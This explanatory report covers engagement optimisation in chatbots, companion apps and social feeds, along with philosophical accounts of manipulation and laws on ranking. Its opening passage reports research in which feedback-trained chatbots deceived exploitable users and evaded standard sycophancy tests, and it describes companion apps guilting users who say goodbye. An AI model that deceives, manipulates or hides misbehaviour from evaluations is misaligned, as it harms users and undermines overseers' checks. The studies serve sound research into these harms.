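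The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the resulting model no longer lied about successful bookings and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original.

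No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Like the simulations of feeds that learn to change their users' preferences, the experiments show that training will exploit a weakness if users have it. But only a few real users would have to have that weakness, which is a modest assumption. The experiments also suggest a gap in OpenAI's promised checks, because a test that averages over all users could miss a model that misbehaves with one user in fifty.

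### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, adverts. People often end a conversation with a chatbot by saying goodbye, which gives the software a clear sign that they are about to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, neediness or another emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit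 corporation, never used these tactics. Because the audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote, it can't show whether designers asked for these replies or the models picked them up in training.

The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each goodbye with one of six replies, and the person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

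| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

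Because people were randomly assigned, it is clear that the replies kept them in the chat. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The last reply worked through curiosity, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. An engagement score would count those second goodbyes as successes, much as X's reply weight counted angry replies.

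The tactics add only about three seconds to the average conversation, if one conversation in five includes a goodbye and chatbots answer 37% of goodbyes with a tactic that adds 44 seconds (the average for the five in the table). In the chat records that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye. The tactics could matter more for heavy users, since people said goodbye in over half of the longest conversations. Each participant in the experiment had only one chat, with an unfamiliar companion, so the experiment can't show whether such replies bring people back the next day.

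Companies might avoid these tactics if they drove customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The exchange with the grabbed arm raised the average rating from 46 to 74 out of 100. The curiosity hook, which had kept people longest, made no detectable difference. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark patterns also raised sales without making customers angry.

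### Companions and loneliness

A user might put up with an AI companion's clingy goodbyes if it made her less lonely. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

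Following the same people over time gives slightly stronger evidence than surveying them once. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But a user whose friends had moved away could show the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out. The study corrected for this statistically, but the correction works only if its assumptions hold.

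Randomised trials have mostly found that companions make little difference to loneliness over a few weeks:

- SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial with nearly 300 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely. Those who talked to a highly supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.
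- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day. The trial lasted 21 days, included 183 people and found no overall effect on loneliness, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The word games turned out to be more habit-forming than the companion.

With about 100 students per group, the first trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 SD or more, so a small benefit from the chatbot remains possible. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that talking to a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness, because people feel heard. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is two weeks later.

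These trials compare a companion with some other activity. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to testing how a company tunes its chatbot. In trials with 3,534 people, the researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not measurably improve. A company that tracked only return visits could mistake this attachment for satisfaction, as with the moreish videos in the two-selves model. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so A/B tests might favour a chatbot that seems merely friendly.

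Ordinary assistants may affect loneliness too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Participants also met more people face to face, but their general emotional state did not change significantly.

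About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so flattery or companionship probably explains little of the result. A more likely cause is that people asked colleagues and friends for help they would otherwise have got from the chatbot, as about 8% of those on the longer break said they did. The participants knew what they had given up, and the evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.03). The effect did not vary with how many minutes people usually spent with AI each day, but it was larger for those who had held an account longer. Two weeks after the break, the gap was 0.16 SD among the 442 who answered a further survey.

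### Adverts and sponsored advice

Advertisers can learn more from a conversation than from a click. Someone who asks a chatbot which tent will suit two children in Scotland in May is probably about to buy one, while someone who pauses on a picture of a tent may just like camping. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see on its other services. It said it would not base adverts on conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. The change did not initially apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

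OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. It said the adverts would be labelled and separate from answers, and would not influence them. It also promised not to share users' conversations with advertisers, show adverts near topics such as health and politics, or optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it. That month, Anthropic said its rival chatbot, Claude, would stay free of adverts, partly because adverts would give the company a reason to prolong conversations.

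OpenAI keeps adverts separate from answers, which addresses the most direct conflict of interest, in which a seller pays for a recommendation. But the company still has the same incentive as the operator of a feed to prolong use, because longer conversations have room for more adverts. Its promise not to optimise for time spent therefore matters as much as its labelling of adverts, and is harder for outsiders to check.

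Users may not notice if a company mixes adverts into answers. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised product mentions into its replies. Their 179 participants struggled to spot the adverts and preferred replies with hidden ones. This preference doesn't show that users would buy the products, but it does mean that user ratings would do little to discourage hidden adverts and could reward them.

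### Training for long-term well-being

If approval is a poor target, companies could train chatbots on how people's lives go afterwards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one opt-in mode built for long-term well-being. They would keep training on immediate preferences for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result at once.

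One example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but hearing it for weeks can lead the person to put off looking honestly at the relationship. Ratings of individual replies would not reflect that delay.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The cheapest would score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive one would come from a second model trained to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The most expensive would follow up with users after days or weeks and favour the conversations that left them with less regret or a clearer view of their situation. Users would also choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with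 them, or a coach that challenges them.

Critics can object that this invites paternalism, because somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. A company that trains a chatbot to push people towards its own idea of a good life may have more influence over them than a company whose chatbot flatters them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see a short reason whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want auditors to examine those as well.

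The reply is persuasive for someone who asks for a coach, much as most participants in Allcott and colleagues' trial chose to limit their own apps. It is less persuasive for a user who is absorbed in flattering conversations and sees no reason to change modes. The default is not neutral either, since training on approval also pushes people in a direction that somebody chose.

Measurement may prove harder than consent. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up surveys would be sparse and intrusive, and their paper reports no model trained in this way. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot can also influence delayed ratings, as well as immediate ones. If the woman with the café loses her savings, a model rewarded for low regret could earn its reward by persuading her that the loss was worthwhile. Her bank balance would be harder to manipulate, but few people would want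 to share theirs with a chatbot company, and it would measure only a small part of how her life was going.

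## When influence undermines autonomy

A chatbot influences what its user does next whether it flatters her or coaches her, and that is not wrong in itself. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) points out that a passenger who warns a driver about an obstacle also influences the driver. The complaint about feeds and adverts is that some influence leaves people less in charge of their own lives, even if it doesn't harm their mood or finances.

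### Acting on desires one endorses

Autonomy is the ability to govern one's own life. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting another video, from second-order desires, which are about what to want. A woman still watching at midnight may wish she didn't want the next video. She acts on a desire she endorses if she puts the phone down, but if she keeps watching, she is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, a "passive bystander" to the forces that move him. The two-selves model similarly separates impulse from reflection.

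On one account, people are autonomous when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, require only that people could in principle examine and endorse their reasons, not that they do so every time. They also require people to be competent, meaning able to think through a choice and act on the conclusion. An interface that rushes or distracts someone can therefore reduce her autonomy without changing her values.

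Endorsement alone can be a poor guide to whether a desire is autonomous. After months of watching dieting videos, a girl may come to endorse her wish to be thinner. Her first-order and second-order desires now agree, so Frankfurt's account gives no reason to object. The philosopher John Christman proposed a further condition, roughly that she would still accept the desire if she knew how she acquired it.

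### Between persuasion and coercion

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh, as when a shop tells a cyclist that its lamp is brighter than hers. Coercion leaves them only one reasonable option, as when an employer threatens to sack a courier unless she buys his lamp. Both are usually done openly. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term, predictably changes behaviour through how options are presented, without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a shop might list its brightest lamp first.

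Manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* asks whether all influence between the two is manipulation, and notes that philosophers agree little about nudges. Susser and colleagues think that only some nudges manipulate. Nutrition labels don't, because they help people reflect. Putting healthy food at eye level plausibly does, because it influences diners without their noticing, though the benefit may justify it.

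### Rival accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The weaknesses may be common biases or one person's particular fears. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on an internal Facebook document about detecting when young people felt "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts at teenagers.

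On this view, manipulation does some harm even when it benefits the person, because the harm is to how she decides. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that influence can be manipulative without being hidden. One of his examples is a father who stops his daughter from visiting New York by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Another is Zaire, an online marketing expert about to turn 30. She knows exactly why she sees so many adverts for baby products, yet she starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

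Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence test makes manipulation depend on the victim. By that test, a car salesman who plays on two customers' pride has manipulated only the one who doesn't notice, although he did the same thing to both. Klenk worries that the test encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies.

In Klenk's own account, influence is manipulative if the influencer chooses a method without caring whether it shows people reasons to do what the influencer wants. A meditation app's developer might send a reminder because it shows users why a pause would do them good, or just because reminders increase use. Only the second reminder is manipulative, even if the wording is identical. Much ordinary selling would also count as manipulation. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. A regulator who relied on his test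 would therefore still have to show why a particular case was objectionable.

The legal scholar Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, focuses more on how software changes the nudge. A speed hump is a fixed nudge that slows ambulances as well as speeding cars. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, recalculates from her new position. Yeung uses the term hypernudge for a personal choice environment that is continually adjusted in this way. The software adjusts it to the person's behaviour and to trends across the population, and sends data back to the company for other uses.

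Hypernudging has acceptable uses, such as a map that helps a driver get home. But Yeung doubts that consent can make commercial hypernudging legitimate. She cites an estimate that reading all the privacy policies a person is asked to accept would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that people who agree to share their data have not thereby agreed to be deceived.

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, agree with Klenk that manipulation need not be hidden. They count it as manipulation when someone undermines a person's power to decide, for instance by preying on her emotions or passing whims, in order to change her behaviour. They consider manipulation more serious when it is more likely to work and when it leads to a much worse choice. By this standard, they regard most targeted adverts as a minor wrong.

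Benn and Lazar worry more about what they call stochastic manipulation, in which a small chance of influencing each person adds up to a large effect on a group. For example, a message that changes one decision in 200 has little power over any one reader, but a company that shows it to 100 million people changes 500,000 decisions. They object to a few companies having that much power, and they think individual users' consent can't make it legitimate.

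### Do behavioural signals work against endorsed desires?

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's account to social media feeds. Brown argues that recommender systems push people away from desires they endorse because the systems learn mainly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to those desires. If a user pauses on a video for twelve seconds, the software records the same twelve seconds whether she enjoys such videos, hated this one, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or stopped because her husband had started talking to her. Brown adds that such a pause is barely a decision.

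If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, optimising for it pushes them away from what they endorse only when its errors tend to favour impulse. Lerman's argument about quick emotional reactions gives a reason to expect this, and the Twitter audit's results for political tweets are consistent with it. Brown's argument is stronger against pauses and replies than against likes, which matched users' values better than replies did in Epstein and colleagues' study of X.

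### Replies in defence of feeds

A feed doesn't undermine autonomy merely by changing someone's tastes, since every environment shapes what people want. Parents, schools and shop windows all do, and Yeung accepts that people always choose from a limited set of options that others have influenced. But unlike a bookshop's window, a feed can be rearranged each time a particular person pauses, and thousands of arrangements can be tested to find the one that person is least able to resist.

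Users also choose their feeds and adapt to them. They can skip videos, follow new accounts or leave. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* rejects the argument that people have little or no control over automated influence, citing evidence on targeted adverts and how people control their attention. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does.

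This is a good reason not to treat users as puppets, but adapting to a feed takes more than knowing there is an agenda behind it. Brown notes that people's theories about their feeds are often wrong, and even a correct one may not help. Klenk imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that radicals on Twitter are trying to provoke her and still comes away more resentful of the left.

Filtering can also enlarge people's real choices. Benn and Lazar concede that nobody could find their way around a practically infinite internet without it. Brown gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. She probably would not have asked for these series, so a feed limited to what she requested might have delayed the discovery.

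But Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees videos aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must be behaving like one, and distances herself from her family. The software had recommended the videos only because she lives in a Muslim neighbourhood of London. A feed is a more reliable source of self-knowledge if users can find out why it shows them something.

The last reply is that software has no intentions and so can't manipulate anyone. This is a problem for Susser and colleagues' definition if nobody at the company intended the effect. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation by a system's function rather than by anyone's intention. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people engaged, and it chooses videos without regard to whether the viewer has a reason to watch them. Klenk admits that the account still needs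 work to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative.

### Autoplay, dieting videos and a well-timed advert

Three cases show where these accounts disagree. In the first, a streaming service shows a ten-second countdown after a film and then plays another. In the second, a girl who worries about her weight pauses on dieting videos, and her feed fills with them. In the third, software infers that a woman is feeling low and picks that moment to show her an advert for an expensive skin cream.

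| Question | Autoplay | Dieting videos | Timed advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work against desires she endorses? (Frankfurt, Brown) | Only if she meant to stop | Yes, unless the videos have changed what she endorses | Only if she wouldn't endorse buying the cream |
| Is it hidden influence that exploits a weakness? (Susser and colleagues) | Doubtful | Hidden, but perhaps not intended | Yes |
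| Is it indifferent to giving her reasons? (Klenk) | Yes, if its function is to prolong viewing | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a hypernudge? (Yeung) | Only if the software adapts it to her | Yes | Yes |
| Does it undermine her power to decide? (Benn and Lazar) | Perhaps, but little is at stake | Yes, and seriously if it worsens an illness | Yes, though it may well fail |

The accounts differ most clearly on autoplay. Susser and colleagues think the arrangement of food in a cafeteria may manipulate diners even though they can see the food. A viewer who can see the autoplay countdown may likewise not realise how much it affects her. Klenk's test doesn't depend on what she realises, but on why the company uses autoplay. On Frankfurt's account, the answer depends on the viewer, since the same countdown suits someone who planned to watch two films but works against someone who planned to sleep.

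The dispute over the dieting videos is about intention. A feed can show a girl a run of them without anyone choosing to target her insecurity. Susser and colleagues' definition would fit better if staff discovered the pattern and kept it because it increased viewing. Klenk's and Yeung's accounts allow an objection even if no one at the company has noticed the pattern.

The advert looks like manipulation on most of the accounts. Susser and colleagues condemn a similar case, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people who seem depressed at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. But small changes to the case make the accounts disagree again. For example, a charity might advertise a helpline at those times because that is when people have most reason to call. This isn't manipulation on Klenk's test if the charity chose the timing to make that reason clear. The hidden timing could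 still wrong people on Susser and colleagues' view, even if the help they get outweighs the harm.

Suppose the skin-cream company adds a label: "We chose this moment because you seemed unhappy." The influence is no longer hidden, but it may still work. The company might have added the label because it increases sales. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that being open about an algorithm can itself manipulate people. In Summers and colleagues' experiments, adverts changed how people saw themselves only when those people knew the adverts were targeted.

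### Measuring a loss of autonomy

Researchers could ask people the next day whether they regret a purchase or an hour spent watching videos. Regret is a sign that someone acted against a desire she endorses, but people also regret choices that nobody manipulated, such as seeing a bad film on a friend's advice. The measure also misses the girl who has come to endorse her diet, and anyone who is pleased with a choice she was tricked into making.

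A second measure is how often people use controls such as "not interested". Frequent use suggests that a feed keeps showing people things they don't want, but people who rarely use the controls may still be unhappy with the feed. Brown notes that many users see no value in the controls they have.

Researchers could also ask what people would pay for a limit on their own use. Paying to lock an app at midnight is evidence of a second-order desire. In Allcott and colleagues' trial, most people set effective limits without being paid to, which is similar evidence. But people who underestimate temptation will offer too little, as will those who can't spare the money. The measure is weakest for the hidden influence that worries Susser and colleagues, because people won't pay to escape an influence they haven't noticed.

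A trial could test for hidden influence by telling a random half of the audience how an advert was targeted. If 30 in 1,000 people bought a skin cream without the explanation and 12 in 1,000 bought it with one, 18 of the 30 sales would seem to have depended on concealment. However, Benn and Lazar cite experiments in which disclosure helped brands that people trusted but put people off brands they didn't trust, so some of the 18 lost sales might reflect distrust of the company.

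Klenk's test requires evidence about companies rather than users. Internal records can show whether a company would have kept a feature that informed people but didn't increase use or sales. The FTC's allegation that Amazon rejected clearer designs because they reduced revenue is evidence of this kind.

None of these measures would detect stochastic manipulation, because each person's regret could be slight even if the company had great power over the whole group. Measuring that power would require data on how many decisions a company can change, and Benn and Lazar point out that the companies keep this data private.

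## Ranking by something other than engagement

A company that stops ranking by engagement still has to put its posts in some order. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Ranking | What goes in | How the software orders posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | The accounts a user follows and the time of each post | Newest first |
| Survey-based | Ratings from the few users who answer surveys | By predicted rating, usually added to the engagement score |
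| Quality-based | Judgements about posts or publishers, such as whether a source is reliable | By a score that rises or falls with quality |
| Diverse engagement | Likes from people who usually disagree | By approval across groups instead of total approval |
| User-controlled | Settings and requests | By fit with the request, usually added to the engagement score |

Only the chronological feed works without predictions. Companies normally combine the others with engagement, so in practice they have to decide how much weight to give each signal.

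### Newest first

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of chronological feeds, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Working with Meta, they gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Including the control groups, the study had more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed used both apps less and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

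They also saw more political posts. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their political knowledge, feelings about the two parties and views on policy did not change detectably.

This is good evidence that switching off the ranking for three months does little to change adults' politics, but weaker evidence that years of ranking had no effect, because the participants had already used ranked feeds for years and their friends still did. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had also taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual.

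An experiment on X suggests that turning off a ranked feed does not necessarily undo its effects. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but those who moved the other way did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed.

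Chronological feeds favour whoever posts most. Suppose a woman follows 60 friends who each post once every three days and ten brands that each post six times a day. The friends produce 20 posts a day and the brands 60, so brands fill three-quarters of her feed. Moehring and colleagues object to chronological feeds partly because these feeds reward this spam-like behaviour. They add that a rule requiring a feed of followed accounts can't work on a service where people don't follow anyone.

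Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar complaint to Australian journalists in September 2026. He said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). In the 2020 experiment, time on Instagram fell by only about 10%. Engagement and time are different measures, but Instagram also now relies far more on videos by strangers, which a feed of followed accounts leaves out.

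Constantin replies that supporters of such feeds want lower engagement. A fall in satisfaction would be a better argument for ranking, and it would be more convincing if Meta published the tests behind it.

### Turning a few survey answers into a ranking

Suppose 100 million people each see 80 posts a day, and the app asks "Was this worth your time?" after one post in 100,000. If 5% of people answer, the company collects 4,000 answers a day, or about 1.5 million a year. The average user sees the question once every three and a half years, so the company can't rank her feed by her own answers.

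Instead, engineers train a model on everybody's answers. Each training example pairs a rating with data the company already had, such as who made the video, how long the person watched and what they had liked before. The model might learn that people give low ratings to videos that they watch to the end but whose authors they never follow. It can then predict how any user would rate any post, including posts that nobody has rated.

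Suppose a gripping clip has an engagement score of 0.30 and a 20% chance of a good rating, while a documentary has an engagement score of 0.20 and a 60% chance. If the ranking multiplies the chance of a good rating by a weight and adds the result to the engagement score, the documentary ranks higher when that weight is above 0.25.

These predictions can be useful even when they are inaccurate. One platform's predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual survey answers, as noted earlier. If ratings and predictions follow a bell curve, showing only the tenth of posts with the highest predicted ratings would raise the average rating by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for perfect predictions. A larger danger than inaccuracy is that people who answer surveys may want different things from those who don't, and the model would apply their tastes to everyone.

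Cunningham and colleagues concluded from their workshop that ranking by engagement retains users well, but that adding predicted survey responses and measures of quality can retain more users. This fits the long Facebook and YouTube tests described earlier, in which demoting poor posts reduced use at first and increased it later. However, companies choose which tests to disclose, so successes may be over-represented.

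Workshop participants also saw diverse engagement as a promising sign of quality. Suppose 12% of Democrats and no Republicans like one post, while 5% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post gets more likes overall, 6% against 5%. A ranking that uses the lower of the two groups' figures puts the second post ahead, by 5% to zero. X's Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts, similarly shows a note only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. The drawback is that this kind of ranking can penalise posts that are valuable to a small group but don't interest anyone else.

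None of these changes has clearly made people happier. Cunningham and colleagues found that new rankings could reduce specific bad experiences, such as harassment, but seldom changed satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary test to detect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also found no detectable change in average well-being. Nobody has tested the effects of using a feed built from stated preferences, like the one in the Twitter audit, for months.

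WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a longer trial that outside researchers planned with Meta employees, in which Facebook would adjust volunteers' feeds over several months in response to their feedback. The trial could show whether the benefits build up, though people who volunteer to give feedback probably care more about their feeds than most users do.

### Steering a feed in ordinary language

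Unlike surveys of what people in general find worthwhile, controls let each person say what she wants. Most feeds already have controls, such as "not interested" buttons, but few people use them, partly because they often don't work. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, studied more than 20,000 YouTube users in 2022 and found that "not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" 43%.

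Buttons also provide very little data. A user who sees 80 posts a day and taps "not interested" once a month gives the software 2,400 records of her behaviour for every explicit request. Unless engineers give requests much more weight, her behaviour will override them, as the European Commission says happens on TikTok. Buttons are also imprecise, because someone who rejects a video about an election can't indicate whether she dislikes politics, the speaker or the shouting.

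Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose letting people type requests, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". Their method adds one term to the usual score:

score = engagement score + w × predicted fit with the request

The number w sets how much the request counts. A language model could judge the fit directly, but it would have to read every item for every request, and a large service may have billions of items. CTRL-Rec does most of this work in advance:

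1. One language model invents requests that users might make, based on real people's film ratings.
2. Another scores how well randomly chosen films match each request. This produced 220,000 examples.
3. The researchers use the examples to train a smaller system that turns requests and films into embeddings, as X does with users and posts.
4. When somebody types a request, the system computes one new embedding and compares it with the stored ones.

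Because the comparison takes little computation, a request can influence the first search for candidates as well as the final order. This matters for someone whose feed has narrowed. If she has watched only cycling videos for months and then asks for history documentaries, a first search that ignores her request may find none, and reordering the candidates would not help her.

Carroll and colleagues got better results by combining ranks instead of scores. Suppose one film is 40th by engagement and 2nd by fit, and another is 5th by engagement and 60th by fit. With equal weights, the first film has an average rank of 21 and the second 32.5, so the first appears higher.

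The researchers tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Compared with the usual filters, it made them feel more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, and their engagement did not fall. That is encouraging, but 19 film enthusiasts are a small and unusual sample, and people choose a film more deliberately than they scroll through a feed.

The matching is also imperfect. When the researchers asked for films with a green ogre, the system correctly returned two *Shrek* films, then filled the list with *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. Such a mistake is harmless in a list of films, but it would matter more if a user had asked never to see videos about dieting.

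The choice of w could decide whether such a control changes anything. Carroll and colleagues say a platform could tune w or let users set it. A company that tunes w through A/B tests on time spent would lower it whenever people's requests made them watch less, even if they made those requests in order to watch less. Letting the user set w avoids this. She might still ask for more history documentaries than she wants to watch, but she would find that out and could change the setting herself.

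### The Better Feeds proposals

Moehring and colleagues argue that the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones is a false one, because personalised rankings can also serve people's long-term interests. Besides the year-long holdouts described earlier, they want platforms to:

- publish the data and weights that go into their rankings
- publish how they measure long-term value to users, and the measures by which they judge their product teams
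- offer a choice of rankings, at least one of them designed for long-term value
- let people say what they want to see or block, and honour it
- give minors a ranking designed for long-term value by default, or one without personalisation if the platform doesn't know enough to build it.

Outside the United States, they would make long-term value the default for adults too. They would also have platforms publish samples of widely seen posts and measure harm to groups at particular risk.

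Publishing the measures used to judge product teams may be the most useful of these proposals, because a platform could offer an excellent alternative ranking and still reward its staff for drawing people back to the old one.

Companies can object to the cost. In the earlier example, a user brings in 16 cents of advertising revenue a day. If a chronological feed cut her use by 20%, the company would lose about $11.70 a year from her, or $1.17 billion a year from 100 million such users. Adding surveys and quality signals should cost much less, and could pay for itself if it keeps people from leaving, except when a change lowers retention, as demoting sensitive posts often does.

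Somebody also has to define long-term value. Ranking by whether users say something was worth their time favours documentaries, while ranking by whether it made them feel good favours cute animal videos. Neither favours a distressing report about a war. Quality scores raise the same problem, since a company that demotes uncivil posts may demote angry protests along with insults. Offering several rankings lets users make some of this choice themselves, although most will keep the default. Ranking by engagement involves a similar choice, because somebody has to set the weights on likes and replies.

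Finally, people will try to game any new measure. If predicted ratings decided which videos spread, creators would end their videos by asking for five stars, as many now ask for likes. Surveys have some protection because the company chooses whom to ask. A fraudster with 1,000 fake accounts among 100 million users would receive only about one in every 100,000 survey questions. Surveys offer much less protection against a false but uplifting story, because readers who believe it will sincerely say it was worth their time.

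### Laws on ranking

Several governments have decided not to wait for companies to choose.

| Law | Whom it protects | Effect on ranking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Everyone on very large platforms | Platforms must offer an option without profiling | In force |
| California's SB 976 | Minors | No feed based on past behaviour without a parent's consent | A judge refused to block it in August 2026 |
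| California's September 2026 package | Under-16s | No personalised recommendation feeds | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill | Everyone | Platforms must offer users a choice of default feed | Before parliament in late November 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | Minors | Stated preferences come first, and signals from behaviour are off by default | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |

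Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as her interests. A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement, like the most-watched list described earlier. The option helps only people who find it and can keep it switched on. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling, after the rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. Meta's settlement with the American states also requires it to provide teenagers with a feed without personalisation, but only as an option.

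Australia's bill is meant to make the option easier to find. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users of the choice, according to Associated Press' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the government made a deal with the Greens on 24 November to secure support for the bill. Hutchinson suggests that the law could become a test case for the effects of ranking. It would be a better test if platforms sent the notifications at randomly chosen times, because people who choose a chronological feed will differ from those who don't.

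California's SB 976 goes further for children. It also limits the default feed for minors to one hour a day and requires platforms to assess users' ages by 2027. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked Judge Edward Davila to suspend the law's main provisions, arguing that choosing posts is a form of speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, reports that he refused on 5 August. He accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement, but held that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that someone will watch them, not to express a view about cats.

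The decision was preliminary, and the companies could still win the case. A platform that promotes civil or reliable posts is also making the kind of value judgement that the judge considered expressive, so American lawmakers may find it easier to restrict the use of behavioural data than to require a better ranking.

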